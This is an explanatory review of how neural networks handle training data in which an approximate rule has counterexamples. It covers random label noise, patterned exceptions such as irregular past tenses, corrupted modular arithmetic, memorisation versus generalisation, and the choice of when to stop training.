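# How neural networks respond when a rule in their training data has more and more counterexamples

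## What does it mean for a network to follow a rule that is only mostly true?

An approximate rule gives the right answer for most but not all examples in a dataset. Most English verbs form the past tense with *-ed*, but a couple of hundred do not. Photographs of waterbirds usually have water in the background, but some show the birds on land. A neural network trained on such data can ignore the exceptions, memorize them individually, learn a second pattern among them, or replace the rule with a better one. Which of these happens depends on how many exceptions there are, what they have in common, and how hard the better rule is to detect. The outcome matters because two networks that perform equally well on familiar data can give opposite answers when the data change.

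Researchers have studied this under many names. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that uses the bird photographs as its running example, distinguishes two of them. A spurious correlation is a property of the data, such as a background that correlates with the type of bird but has no bearing on what makes a bird a waterbird. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on that correlation. An approximate rule need not be spurious in this sense. The *-ed* rule, for example, is part of English grammar, and a network should not unlearn it.

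### Training, seeds and memorisation

The simplest setting is classification. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, holds 60,000 small pictures, each with one of ten labels, such as cat, truck or frog. A classifier is any function from pictures to labels, and a neural network's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine which function it computes. The weights start out random. The training program takes a batch of labelled examples, measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels (the loss), and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this with new batches, usually going through the whole training set many times. This procedure, called stochastic gradient descent, handles examples that follow a rule and exceptions to it in the same way.

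Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that any set of training data has countless classifiers that fit it perfectly but disagree about items outside it. The network's design and the training method narrow the options, and chance partly determines which of the remaining classifiers the network learns. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

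Networks trained on the same data can generalize very differently depending on the random seed. For *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), Yang and Park trained 278 copies of a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. The copies differed only in their seed, and their final losses all fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then trained each copy further on a new task, judging angles between cities, and tested it on combinations of cities from regions that the new task's training data had never mixed. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, so a single training run is weak evidence about how a training set affects networks in general.

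A network generalises when it gets new items right because it has learned something about how the data arise. It memorises when it fits individual training examples without learning a rule that carries over to new ones. The two can produce the same output. A language model that gives the correct value of 2 to the power 100 may have stored the answer from its training text, or it may be able to multiply. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use this example and define unintended memorisation as the information a model holds about a particular dataset, and generalisation as the information it holds about the process that generated the data. To measure storage alone, they trained models on random strings, which contain nothing general to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight.

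An ideal code needs fewer than 470 bits to record which 100 of 1,000 training items break a rule. About 130 weights can store that much, and networks often have millions. So when a network keeps following an approximate rule, it is seldom because it lacks room for the exceptions.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the classic demonstration of pure memorisation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained standard image networks on them. The networks reached 100% accuracy, or very nearly, on the training set but only about 10% on the test set, which is what guessing among ten classes gives. A network can therefore score perfectly on its training data without having learned any rule.

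### Counterexamples and the rules they separate

A counterexample is a training example whose label contradicts the approximate rule. The counterexample share, ε, is the fraction of training examples that are counterexamples. An exact rule is a competing rule that gives the right answer for every training example, including the counterexamples.

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, built a task with one exact rule and one approximate rule. Each input is five whole numbers from 0 to 19. Under the exact rule, the label records whether their sum is odd or even. The approximate rule uses whether the largest number is odd or even. The two rules agree on 3, 8, 14, 6, 5, since both 14 and the sum, 36, are even. Changing the 5 to a 4 makes the sum odd but leaves the largest number even, so the new sequence is a counterexample to the approximate rule. Chou and Hoang could set ε to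 any value they liked by choosing how many counterexamples to include.

A network may learn an approximate rule even when the exact rule fits better, largely because the approximate rule is usually more extractable, meaning that a learner can more easily detect the relevant feature in the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label (1 − ε for an approximate rule), from its availability, how easily a network can get at it. In the paper's experiments, networks could rely on a sufficiently available feature over a more predictive one. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) measures extractability by the number of bits needed to encode the labels with a model that predicts the feature. The harder a feature is to detect, the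 more bits are needed. Detecting whether a sequence of ten numbers contains a 1 required about 280 bits, while detecting whether it contains two equal neighbours required about 250,000.

Counterexamples come in three kinds, and much confusion comes from treating a result about one kind as a result about all of them.

*Random mislabelling*, also called label noise, means wrong labels that follow no pattern. For example, an annotator might hit the wrong key and label a truck as a frog. Nothing in the picture predicts that label, so a network can fit it only by memorising it.

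*Patterned exceptions* can be recognised from the input and share a regularity of their own. For example, *sing*, *ring* and *drink* become *sang*, *rang* and *drank*. A verb's sound hints that it belongs to this family, which forms the past tense in its own way. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, uses a simpler case in which a network must reproduce a sine curve, except that every point between 0.55 and 0.70 on the horizontal axis is 0.8 higher. The exceptions can be identified by their position, and adding 0.8 to the sine curve gives the correct value for all of them.

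*Counterexamples that favour an exact rule* include the sequence 3, 8, 14, 6, 4, which contradicts the largest-number rule but follows the sum rule. Every other example in the set also follows the sum rule, so a network that computes sums has no exceptions to deal with. Jha and colleagues divide this kind of counterexample into two types. In their task, the label depends on a harder property, such as two equal neighbours, and the number 2 tends to appear in sequences that have that property. A counterexample can have the easy feature (the 2) without the hard one, or the hard one without the easy one. In real language tasks, it is often simple to produce many counterexamples with only the easy feature, but difficult or impossible to find ones with only the hard feature.

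The borders between the kinds are less firm than the labels suggest. *Go* and *went* show this nicely. Sabatelli uses the pair to introduce systematic exceptions, whereas Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, use it as an example of something to memorise. The latter seems the better fit, because nothing about the form of *go* predicts *went*. In their mathematical model a rule produces most labels and a coin toss produces the rest, and the coin-toss labels stand for facts worth keeping. To the learner these facts are indistinguishable from label noise. The difference lies entirely in the grading: an evaluator who wants the stored answers back counts them as knowledge, and one who wants the rule counts them as errors. (Farné and colleagues also write ε, but for the share of coin-toss labels.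 Half of those agree with the rule by luck, so their ε of 0.2 is a counterexample share of 0.1.)

When exceptions follow a pattern, the main rule and the pattern combine to make an exact rule, such as "add *-ed* unless the verb sounds like *sing*". If a learner cannot detect the pattern, the exceptions are effectively random to that learner.

The same number of wrong answers can affect a network differently depending on whether the errors are random or follow a consistent rule. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained language models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a false one. The false solutions contained either random errors or errors from one consistent false rule. He compared the probability a model gave the correct solution with the total it gave to all the false ones his error generator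 could produce. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would put 50% on the correct solution. A model with 86 million weights put 59.0% there when the errors were random, and a model of the same size put 48.8% there when they followed the false rule. The gap is modest, and smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution in either case.

### Four learners and a thousand items

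In a simple example, a network is trained on 1,000 items with two equally common labels. The approximate rule is right for 900 of them and wrong for 100, so ε is 0.1. An exact rule fits all 1,000. The network is then tested on two sets of items. The first contains new items from the same mix, again with 10% counterexamples. The second is a reversed test set, which is one where the approximate rule is wrong on all or most items. In this example, it is wrong on all of them.

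| Learner | Same mix | Reversed | Same mix, any ε | Reversed, any ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the approximate rule | 90% | 0% | 1 − ε | 0 |
| Follows the exact rule | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Matches probabilities | 82% | 10% | (1 − ε)² + ε² | ε |
| Pure memoriser | 50% | 50% | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The learner that matches probabilities follows the approximate rule as often as the rule held in training. If the rule held nine times in ten, the learner gives the rule's answer to 90% of new items and the opposite answer to the other 10%, but it cannot distinguish the counterexamples from the items that obey the rule. It is right when it follows the rule on an item that obeys it (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) and when it happens to deviate on a counterexample (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Its accuracy is therefore 82%, compared with 90% for always following the rule.

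Networks can break a rule on new inputs about as often as it was broken in their training data. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained image networks to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into animals and objects, after relabelling 30% of the training cats as objects. Networks that fitted this training set perfectly then labelled roughly 30% of new cats as objects, but rarely mislabelled other animals.

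The pure memoriser scores at chance on new items because it has stored nothing about them. With k equally common classes, chance is 1/k. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the same figure as the ceiling for a model trained on random labels. The pure memoriser is also the least realistic row. Suppose the learner instead gives each new item the label of the most similar stored one. If similarity depends only on the feature that the approximate rule uses, one stored neighbour in ten will be a counterexample, and the learner belongs in the row above. Researchers call such learners exemplar-based, as opposed to rule-based.

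The table has no row for one common combination, in which a network applies the approximate rule to everything new and memorises the 100 counterexamples. Such a network scores 100% on its training data, 90% on the mix and 0% on the reversed set. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) analyses a simplified network with one setting that ranges from pure rule to pure lookup table. A pure rule cannot store exceptions and a pure lookup table cannot generalise, but settings in between can do both, though sometimes with mistakes.

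The table also assumes that an exact rule exists. Under random mislabelling there is none, and the scores depend on whether the test labels contain errors too. If the test labels are clean, the rule-follower scores 100% and the probability matcher 90%. If they are as noisy as the training labels, the same behaviour scores 90% and 82%. Before comparing numbers from two papers, it is worth checking whether each used clean or noisy test labels.

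### Why ordinary test accuracy hides the rule

If *a* is a network's accuracy on items that obey the approximate rule and *b* is its accuracy on counterexamples, its accuracy on the ordinary mix is (1 − ε)*a* + ε*b*, where ε is the share of counterexamples. Only *b* distinguishes a network that follows the exact rule from one that follows the approximate rule, and its weight is only ε. When counterexamples make up 10% of the mix, a network that has mastered the exact rule scores ten points higher than one that relies entirely on the approximate rule. At 1%, the difference is a single point, which is easy to lose among the ordinary differences between runs. Even at 10%, accuracy on the mix can mislead, because a network that computes the exact rule but gets one item in ten wrong scores 90%, the same as one that always follows the approximate rule. On the reversed set, the first network still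 scores 90%, while the second scores zero.

When the training data has no counterexamples (ε = 0), ordinary test scores can't show which of the rules that fit the data a network has learned. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets. Checking that opening and closing brackets were equal in number gave the right answer for every training string, and so did checking that they nested properly. All 270 networks scored at least 99% on new strings like those in training. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but do not nest, and scored the answers by the nesting rule. One group of networks scored near 0% and another scored high, while a small third group judged these strings by their first bracket alone.

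A score near zero on a reversed set is therefore strong evidence that a network reliably computes the approximate rule, since guessing would score 50% on a two-way question. Chou and Hoang trained one-layer transformers with counterexample shares of 10% and 30%. Depending on the configuration, these averaged 90–100% on items that obeyed the rule and 1–20% on the reversed set.

Scores in the middle are much harder to interpret. They may come from guessing, from probability matching, from some third rule, or from averaging over runs that did opposite things. Ma and Xu (2025) report an example of such averaging in *Implicit In-Context Learning*. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini, in its prompt and without further training, a small invented language in which some nouns took a regular plural ending and others did not. In one version, 75.5% of the plurals shown had the regular ending, and o3-mini used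 it on 75.6% of new nouns. That average is what probability matching would produce, but the individual runs split: some used the ending every time, and others rarely or never did. Human adults in the original experiment split in much the same way. Outcomes are called bimodal when repeated runs fall into two separate groups like this, and their mean describes hardly any of the individual runs.

### Share and number

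A network's response to counterexamples probably depends on both their number and their share of the training data. If one per cent of the examples are counterexamples, a training set of 2,000 contains 20 of them and a set of 200,000 contains 2,000. Twenty are easy to memorise one by one, and many rules would fit them by accident. Most of those rules would not fit 2,000. The share determines how often counterexamples appear in a training batch, and so how much of each weight update comes from examples that obey the rule.

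Most experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of counterexamples from the effect of their proportion, because they keep the size of the training set roughly or exactly fixed. Jha and colleagues always started from 200,000 examples and added counterexamples to them. They report a change of behaviour at about 2,000 counterexamples, or 1%, and either the number or the percentage could explain it. Sabatelli's training sets have 256 points, so 2.5% exceptions means about six points and 40% means about 102. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) describes a more informative design, in which the size of the training set and the proportion of exceptions vary independently. A switch point is the share or number of counterexamples at which a learner's answers on new items stop following the approximate rule. One found as a percentage in one training set may not hold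 as a percentage in a set a hundred times larger.

The share of counterexamples depends on what one counts. Nakkiran and Bansal mislabelled 30% of the cats, but cats are a tenth of CIFAR-10, so only 3% of the whole training set was wrong. The networks reproduced the 30%. In the second version of Ma and Xu's invented language, six of the nine nouns were irregular, but the regular ending still appeared on 59.2% of the plurals because the regular nouns came up more often.

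## How much random mislabelling can a network absorb and still learn the rule?

In principle, a network can learn the rule despite a great deal of random mislabelling. Random wrong labels don't form a competing rule, so the network only needs to find the most common label for each kind of input. How much mislabelling it can tolerate depends on the number of classes.

### The majority-label limit

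Take k equally common classes and a share ε of wrong labels, spread evenly over the other k − 1 classes. Among training examples that look alike to the learner, the true label has frequency 1 − ε and each wrong label has frequency ε/(k − 1). The true label stays the most common one as long as

1 − ε > ε/(k − 1).

Solving the inequality for ε gives ε < (k − 1)/k. The limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. With ten classes and 80% noise, an example still gets its true label 20% of the time and each wrong label only 8.9% of the time.

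When the fraction of wrong labels, ε, is exactly (k − 1)/k for k classes, all labels are equally common within each class and carry no information about the true class. Above that fraction, they carry some information again. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained networks on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with every label wrong. Each label then rules out one digit. Accuracy on new images fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the networks had learned to avoid the right answer. When the labels were drawn at random from all ten digits, a tenth were right by chance, so ε was 90%, and accuracy was 10.1%.

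Corruption percentages from different papers may not be comparable, because "100% corruption" can mean either that every label is wrong or that every label was redrawn at random. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, redraw labels at random, so their nominal 80% corruption on ten classes is an ε of 72%.

The limit also assumes unlimited data. With a finite number of look-alike examples, the true label's lead over a given rival has to be large enough to distinguish from chance variation. If p is the frequency of the true label and q that of the rival, the lead reaches three standard deviations at about 9[(p + q)/(p − q)² − 1] examples. For ten classes that is three or four examples at 20% noise, about 200 at 80%, and about 4,000 at 88%, so the number of examples matters most near the limit. Which examples count as look-alikes depends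 on the learner. A network that has found the right features can pool thousands of images of a seven, while one that compares raw pixels has few close matches for any of them.

### Wrong labels that all point the same way

The 90% figure depends on errors being scattered across the wrong classes. If every mislabelled cat is labelled a dog, the correct label loses its majority when half the cats are mislabelled, however many classes there are. In general, if errors are spread evenly over r wrong classes, the limit on the mislabelled fraction is r/(r + 1).

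Baygorrea and Gomes tried this too, giving each mislabelled digit the label of the next digit up, with 9 becoming 0. At 40% noise of this kind, the networks gave 21.0% of the mislabelled images their wrong label after one pass through the data, compared with 0.8% under the same share of scattered noise. Hardly any of the 21.0% was memorisation, because a network that made the same mix of predictions without regard to which images were mislabelled would have scored 19.4%. The networks also predicted "4" for correctly labelled 3s about as often as for mislabelled ones, so they had started to learn the error as a general pattern for the digit.

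Similarly, Krestnikov's language models lost their preference for correct solutions when the false ones shared a rule. If the items that break the correct rule can also be identified from the input, the errors become patterned exceptions, which the next section covers.

### Four phases of corrupted arithmetic

It is hard to tell whether a network trained on photographs has learned a rule or memorized many answers. It is much easier with modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers below p and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 97, for example, 60 + 50 gives 13, and there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. A network trains on some of them and has to fill in the others.

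Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained two-layer networks with 500 hidden neurons on tables of sums with random answers mixed in. They varied the share of random answers from 0 to 90% and the share of the table used for training from 10% to 90%. They then sorted the networks by their accuracy on the training labels, including the random ones, and on new sums with correct labels.

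| Phase | New sums | Training labels | What happens to the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | The network memorises most of them |
| Partial inversion | at least 90% | below 90%, but clearly above 1 − ε | It memorises some and corrects the rest |
| Full inversion | at least 90% | about 1 − ε | It corrects practically all of them |
| Memorisation | below 90% | at least 90% | It memorises them and fails on new sums |

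"Inversion" means that the test score is higher than the training score, the reverse of the usual order. In full inversion, the network's answers differ from the training labels only where those labels are wrong. Doshi and colleagues also name two kinds of outright failure, in which both scores are below 90%. In confusion the network never does well, and in forgetting it learns the rule and then loses it.

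One set of runs produced most of these outcomes. With half the table used for training and 35% noise, a network without regularisation ended in coexistence. Doshi and colleagues then added weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. With weight decay at strength 5, the network reached partial inversion. At 15 it reached full inversion, with a training score near 65% and a test score of 100%. At 20 it learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero.

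With more training data, networks can learn the rule despite more mislabelling, because a larger training set contains more correct sums. With ample data, partial inversion occurred even without regularisation. Networks only memorised the training examples when data was very scarce or noise was very high. Weight decay let them learn the rule from a smaller part of the table. Moderate dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also helped them learn the rule, but heavy dropout left too little capacity and caused confusion.

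How can a network hold the rule and hundreds of contradictions to it at once? In this task the answer is visible in the weights. Each neuron that carries the rule has input weights that rise and fall like a cosine as the input number goes from 0 to 96. The neuron adds its values for the two inputs, m and n, and squares the result. The square of a sum contains a product, and a product of two cosines contains a cosine of m + n. After the output weights, each neuron's contribution to a candidate answer q includes the term

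cos(2πs(m + n − q)/97),

where s is the neuron's frequency. This term is at its maximum for every neuron when q is the correct answer. For any other q, neurons with different frequencies disagree and largely cancel, as do the leftover terms from the squaring. The rule is therefore the joint product of many periodic neurons. The memorising neurons have irregular weights.

Doshi and colleagues confirmed these separate roles by deleting neurons from a network in the coexistence phase. Deleting the least periodic neurons first removed the network's memorised errors and kept it accurate on new sums, while starting with the most periodic ones made it worse at new sums and left the errors. Weight decay and dropout turned memorising neurons into periodic ones. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their outputs.

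These results don't establish a single critical share of mislabelled examples that applies to all networks. Networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, tolerated less noise than those trained with squared error and reached inversion only within a narrow range of weight decay. Small transformers reached full inversion only with weight decay. Timing also varies. Networks on this task often fit their training labels long before they generalise, a delay known as grokking, and a later section covers how this delay differs between seeds.

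### Rules hidden under memorised noise

A low test score looks like evidence that the noise has destroyed the rule. It may only have covered it up.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, using half of the 12,769 sums and up to 80% noise. The networks used ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, and trained for 200,000 passes through the data. At 80% noise, about 1,280 training labels are right and 5,100 are wrong. An ideal learner could still easily identify addition as the rule, because a rival rule that never agreed with addition would match only about 46 of the labels by chance. But in the trained networks, the memorised labels badly corrupted answers to new sums.

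Liu and Lu then filtered the weights. Each hidden neuron has three lists of 113 weights, one for each input number and one for the answer. For each neuron, they broke the answer list down into its component frequencies, picked the strongest, and removed all other frequencies from the three lists. The filtered network scored nearly 100% on new sums, even after training with 80% noise. A network built from the removed parts still gave many of the memorised wrong answers and did poorly on new sums.

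The filter is based on the fact that addition has a periodic solution, but it leaves the phases of the waves unchanged. For a neuron to help with addition, the phases of its two input waves must add up to the phase of its answer wave. Liu and Lu found that they approximately did, so this relation must have come from training rather than from the filter. The method requires someone who already knows what form the rule takes, which limits its use elsewhere.

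Filtering also worked on a transformer, though the effect was smaller. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer raised accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong training labels that the network reproduced from 100% to 36.8%. Selecting whole neurons helped the two-layer networks much less than filtering did. In Liu and Lu's ReLU networks, the same neurons seem to carry some of both the rule and the noise. In Doshi and colleagues' deletion experiments, which used squaring neurons and 35% noise, the two sat in largely separate neurons.

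Image networks also contain usable information that their answers don't reflect. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained several standard networks on partly random labels, in most cases until the networks fitted nearly all of them. They then built a separate classifier from the activity in one internal layer. For each label, they found the subspace that the training images with that label mostly occupied, and they assigned a new image to the label whose subspace lay at the smallest angle to it. In all but one case, this classifier had clearly higher test accuracy than the network on at least one layer. For a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, the relative gain reached 119%, which means that accuracy more than doubled. For a smaller convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it reached 189%. The classifier was built using only the corrupted labels, so the extra accuracy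 cannot have come from clean ones.

### Early learning, then memorisation

Baygorrea and Gomes tracked when networks learn the rule, epoch by epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training set). They trained plain multilayer perceptrons with 670,000 weights on MNIST for 200 epochs, with scattered wrong labels and ten seeds per noise level.

| Wrong labels | Mislabelled training images given their true label, epoch 5 | Best test accuracy (mean epoch) | Half the wrong labels memorised by epoch | Test accuracy, epoch 200 |
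|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% (5.6) | 18 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% (4.9) | 20 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% (4.1) | 21 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% (3.1) | 23 | 20.0% |

At epoch 5 the networks had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels, and even at 80% noise they gave most mislabelled images the correct label. By epoch 200 they had memorised 96–98% of the wrong labels and no longer did this.

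The last column is close to 1 − ε, especially at high noise. That is what the probability matcher from the previous section would score on clean labels. Nakkiran and Bansal's networks behaved the same way, mislabelling new cats about as often as cats were mislabelled in their training data.

Cross-entropy loss helps explain why the network learns the rule before it memorises wrong labels. Each example pushes the output towards its own label, by an amount that depends on the gap between that label and the network's current prediction. For a group of images that the network cannot yet tell apart, these pushes balance when the predicted probabilities equal the label frequencies, which are 1 − ε for the true label and ε/(k − 1) for each other one. The network's top answer is then the true label, as long as the noise is below the majority-label limit. Its answers would be less accurate if it picked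 labels at those frequencies instead of always picking the most probable one. To reduce the loss further, the network has to tell individual images apart, and it begins to memorise their labels.

Liu and Lu report the opposite order, with wrong labels fitted first, when each update uses the whole training set at once. Their arithmetic curves show this, and the researchers suggest that a small mislabelled group gets a larger push per example. Their supporting evidence from MNIST is much weaker. With 5% noise, a network agreed with 10.87% of the wrong labels and only 2.86% of the correct ones after one epoch. But a network that is right 2.86% of the time, with its other answers spread over the nine wrong digits, would match a random wrong label in 10.8% of cases, so chance alone accounts for the result. One epoch later, the network agreed with 46.29% of the correct labels and 6.47% of the wrong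 ones.

Larger image classifiers also learn the rule before they fit the wrong labels, but more slowly. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) tracked the number of independent directions in which individual examples pushed a network's last layer. The number is low early in training, because images of the same class push together. It grows as the network fits wrong labels one by one, and falls again once it has fitted them. With half the labels wrong on CIFAR-10, the number peaked at about epoch 52 for a ResNet-18 and epoch 101 for a vision transformer. Of the 100 images that contributed most to the ResNet's peak, 95% were mislabelled. Hard but correctly labelled images contributed almost nothing.

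The measure is indirect, and the epoch at which it peaks is not necessarily the epoch at which the network has memorised half the labels. It is useful here mainly because Bathula and Joshi also applied it to real human mistakes, using a version of CIFAR-10 in which annotators got about 40% of the labels wrong. The same signal appeared, on average 29 epochs before test accuracy began to decline by their criterion. Human errors are less random than artificial noise, so this is some evidence that the sequence isn't an artefact of that noise.

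### When does fitting wrong labels do harm?

Overfitting is benign when a learner fits every wrong label and still predicts new items about as well as possible, and harmful when the wrong labels spoil those predictions. There are clear theoretical examples of both.

A learner that copies the label of the nearest stored example repeats labelling errors at the rate they occur in training. If a fraction ε of the training labels are wrong, its accuracy on clean test labels stays near 1 − ε however much data it has. Taking a vote among many neighbours removes this problem as long as the correct label is still the most common one, but the vote no longer reproduces every training label.

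Overfitting is benign only if fitting each wrong label barely changes the learner's other predictions. Suppose each item has a few strong features that carry the rule and d weak ones that are random and specific to that item. The learner can fit a wrong label by using that item's weak features to adjust its output. Two items' weak features typically overlap by 1/√d, so n such adjustments, with random signs, change the prediction on a new item by about √(n/d). This change is negligible if d is much larger than n.

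Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020) proved a precise version in *Benign overfitting in linear regression*. They studied the weights with the smallest norm that fit noisy data exactly. Up to constants, the noise adds an error proportional to k/n + n/R, where n is the number of examples, k here is the number of strong directions in the data, and R is the effective number of weak ones. Overfitting is therefore benign only when there are far fewer strong directions than examples and far more weak ones. Having more weights than examples is not enough. The MNIST networks had eleven weights per training image and still overfitted harmfully.

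Results for neural networks cover narrower cases. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved that, on data arranged in four clusters, two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights can fit randomly flipped labels and later generalise almost perfectly. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2020) proved that, on clustered data with limited noise, a sufficiently large network first fits the correct labels while its weights are still near their starting values. The weights must move much further to fit the wrong labels, so stopping training early can prevent the network from fitting them. No theorem yet predicts which kind of overfitting a given image network will show at a given ε.

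Making a network larger helps in some settings. In Liu and Lu's experiments, once a network was large enough to fit every wrong label, increasing its size further generally improved accuracy on new sums or left it unchanged. A plausible reason is that larger networks have more room to store the wrong labels without interfering with the rule.

### The switch point depends on when training stops

When wrong labels are scattered across ten classes, the ideal limit is 90% noise. On MNIST, a multilayer perceptron stopped at its best epoch classifies 86.3% of new digits correctly at 80% noise, so its switch point lies between 80% and 90%. The same network trained for 200 epochs has no sharp switch point. Its accuracy falls roughly in step with the noise, and it misclassifies most new digits above about 54% noise, estimated by linear interpolation between the measured points.

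The threshold is lower for harder images. Khanal and Kanan (2021), in *How Does Heterogeneous Label Noise Impact Generalization in Neural Nets?*, corrupted labels in nine of the ten classes and left the tenth clean. Accuracy on the corrupted classes held up until about 80% of their labels were wrong on MNIST, and about 60% on CIFAR-10. The lower figure for CIFAR-10 fits the earlier calculation, because a network that is worse at recognising which images belong together has fewer look-alikes to pool. The clean class was hardly affected at any noise level. Their CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18, also began to memorise the wrong labels when they trained it for too long.

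Choosing when to stop training does not require clean labels. If a network's true accuracy is a, its expected score on held-out items with the same scattered noise is (1 − ε)a + (1 − a)ε/(k − 1), which rises with a as long as ε is below the majority-label limit. With enough noisy items, the best epoch therefore also scores highest. At 80% noise and ten classes, ten points of true accuracy move the measured score by only 1.1 points, or five to six items in a test of 500. Baygorrea and Gomes found that using 500 such items to choose the stopping epoch gave accuracy 3.8 points below that of the best epoch, and that using 5,000 reduced the gap to 0.8 points. Waiting until the training loss levelled off, a common habit, gave accuracy 65 points below that of the best epoch.

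## How do networks handle exceptions that have a pattern of their own?

Fitting a patterned exception can help a network with new items, unlike fitting a randomly mislabelled example. A network that has learned that *sing* becomes *sang* can also get *ring* right. But it has to learn where the pattern stops as well as what the exceptions have in common, or it may turn *bring* into *brang*.

### The past-tense debate

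For decades, researchers argued about whether a single network could learn both regular and irregular English verbs. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network on both, with modest success. Two years later Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued from its systematic errors that no single mechanism could cover both. On the rival dual-mechanism account, a rule produces the regular forms and memory supplies the irregular ones. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed that a more modern network met most of Pinker and Prince's objections, but a year later other researchers found that such networks agreed only weakly with people about invented verbs (both findings are described in Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2025, *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*). So one network can learn a rule and its exceptions, but the two may interfere during training,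 and the network may still treat new words differently from people.

*The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* describes how a child learning English typically says *broke* at first, then *breaked*, and finally *broke* again. Linguists call the middle stage overregularisation, because the child applies the regular rule to an irregular verb. They call a system quasiregular if it has one dominant rule and systematic exceptions, as the English past tense does.

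### A sine curve with one shifted stretch

Sabatelli looked for the same sequence in networks that learn a sine curve instead of language. The curve is sin(2πx) for x from 0 to 1, with one stretch shifted up by 0.8 to form the exceptions. Each network has two hidden layers of 128 units and trains for 1,200 epochs, with regular and exceptional points mixed throughout. Sabatelli ran every experiment with 20 random seeds.

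Two measures describe the outcome. The exception offset is the network's output minus the sine curve, averaged over the middle of the shifted stretch. An offset of 0 means the network follows the rule there, and 0.8 means it has fully learned the exceptions. The overregularisation depth is the highest offset early in training minus the lowest offset that follows.

When about 15% of the points were exceptions, the offset rose to about 0.65 early in training, fell to 0.43, and then climbed towards 0.8. Error on the regular points kept falling during the drop, so the network was getting better at the rule while it got worse at the exceptions. Sabatelli then varied the share of exceptions from 2.5% to 40%, keeping the total at 256 points. The drop shrank from about 0.5 at 2.5% to almost zero at 40%.

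The slide also appeared on two of three other curves. On one, a sine curve with an added bump, the offset dropped from 0.768 to 0.412. On the third curve, f3(x) = 4(x − 0.5)³ + 0.5 sin(4πx), the depth was only 0.005. Sabatelli concludes that both the shape of the rule and the rarity of the exceptions matter, but does not determine which property of the shape is responsible.

The heights of the curves may explain this. In the stretch where Sabatelli measured the offset, the sine curve averages −0.70, so the exceptional targets average only 0.10. A network that output zero everywhere would have an offset of 0.70 without having learned anything about the exceptions. A straight line fitted to the sine curve alone would have an offset of 0.46. The other two curves that produced a slide are also well below zero in that stretch. But f3 averages +0.48 there, so an output of zero gives an offset of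 −0.48, and the offset has no high early value to slide down from.

The first stage may therefore come more from the simple outputs that networks produce early in training than from learning the exceptions. Error on the exceptions fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2 at first, but it could have fallen just as much if the network's output were a nearly flat line. The later stages are easier to interpret. As the network fits the rule, its outputs in the shifted stretch also move towards the rule, and they move further when there are fewer exceptional points to hold them back. Moving the exceptions to a stretch where the sine curve is positive would show how much of the early peak comes from learning them.

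Two-way classification avoids this problem, because a network that has learned nothing scores 50%. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people and small networks learned to sort eight cartoon insects into good and bad. One feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of the insects and the wrong answer for the other two. When a steady 25% of trials showed exceptions, the networks' average accuracy on them was below chance from the first trial until trial 139, with a low of 44%, and then recovered. Unlike the child who starts with *broke*, the networks did not do well on the exceptions before getting worse.

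At first, the hidden layers of these networks represented the two exceptions like rule-following insects. Later in training, they separated the exceptions from those insects along a second direction. Networks whose hidden layers used more independent directions also classified the exceptions more accurately (r = 0.70).

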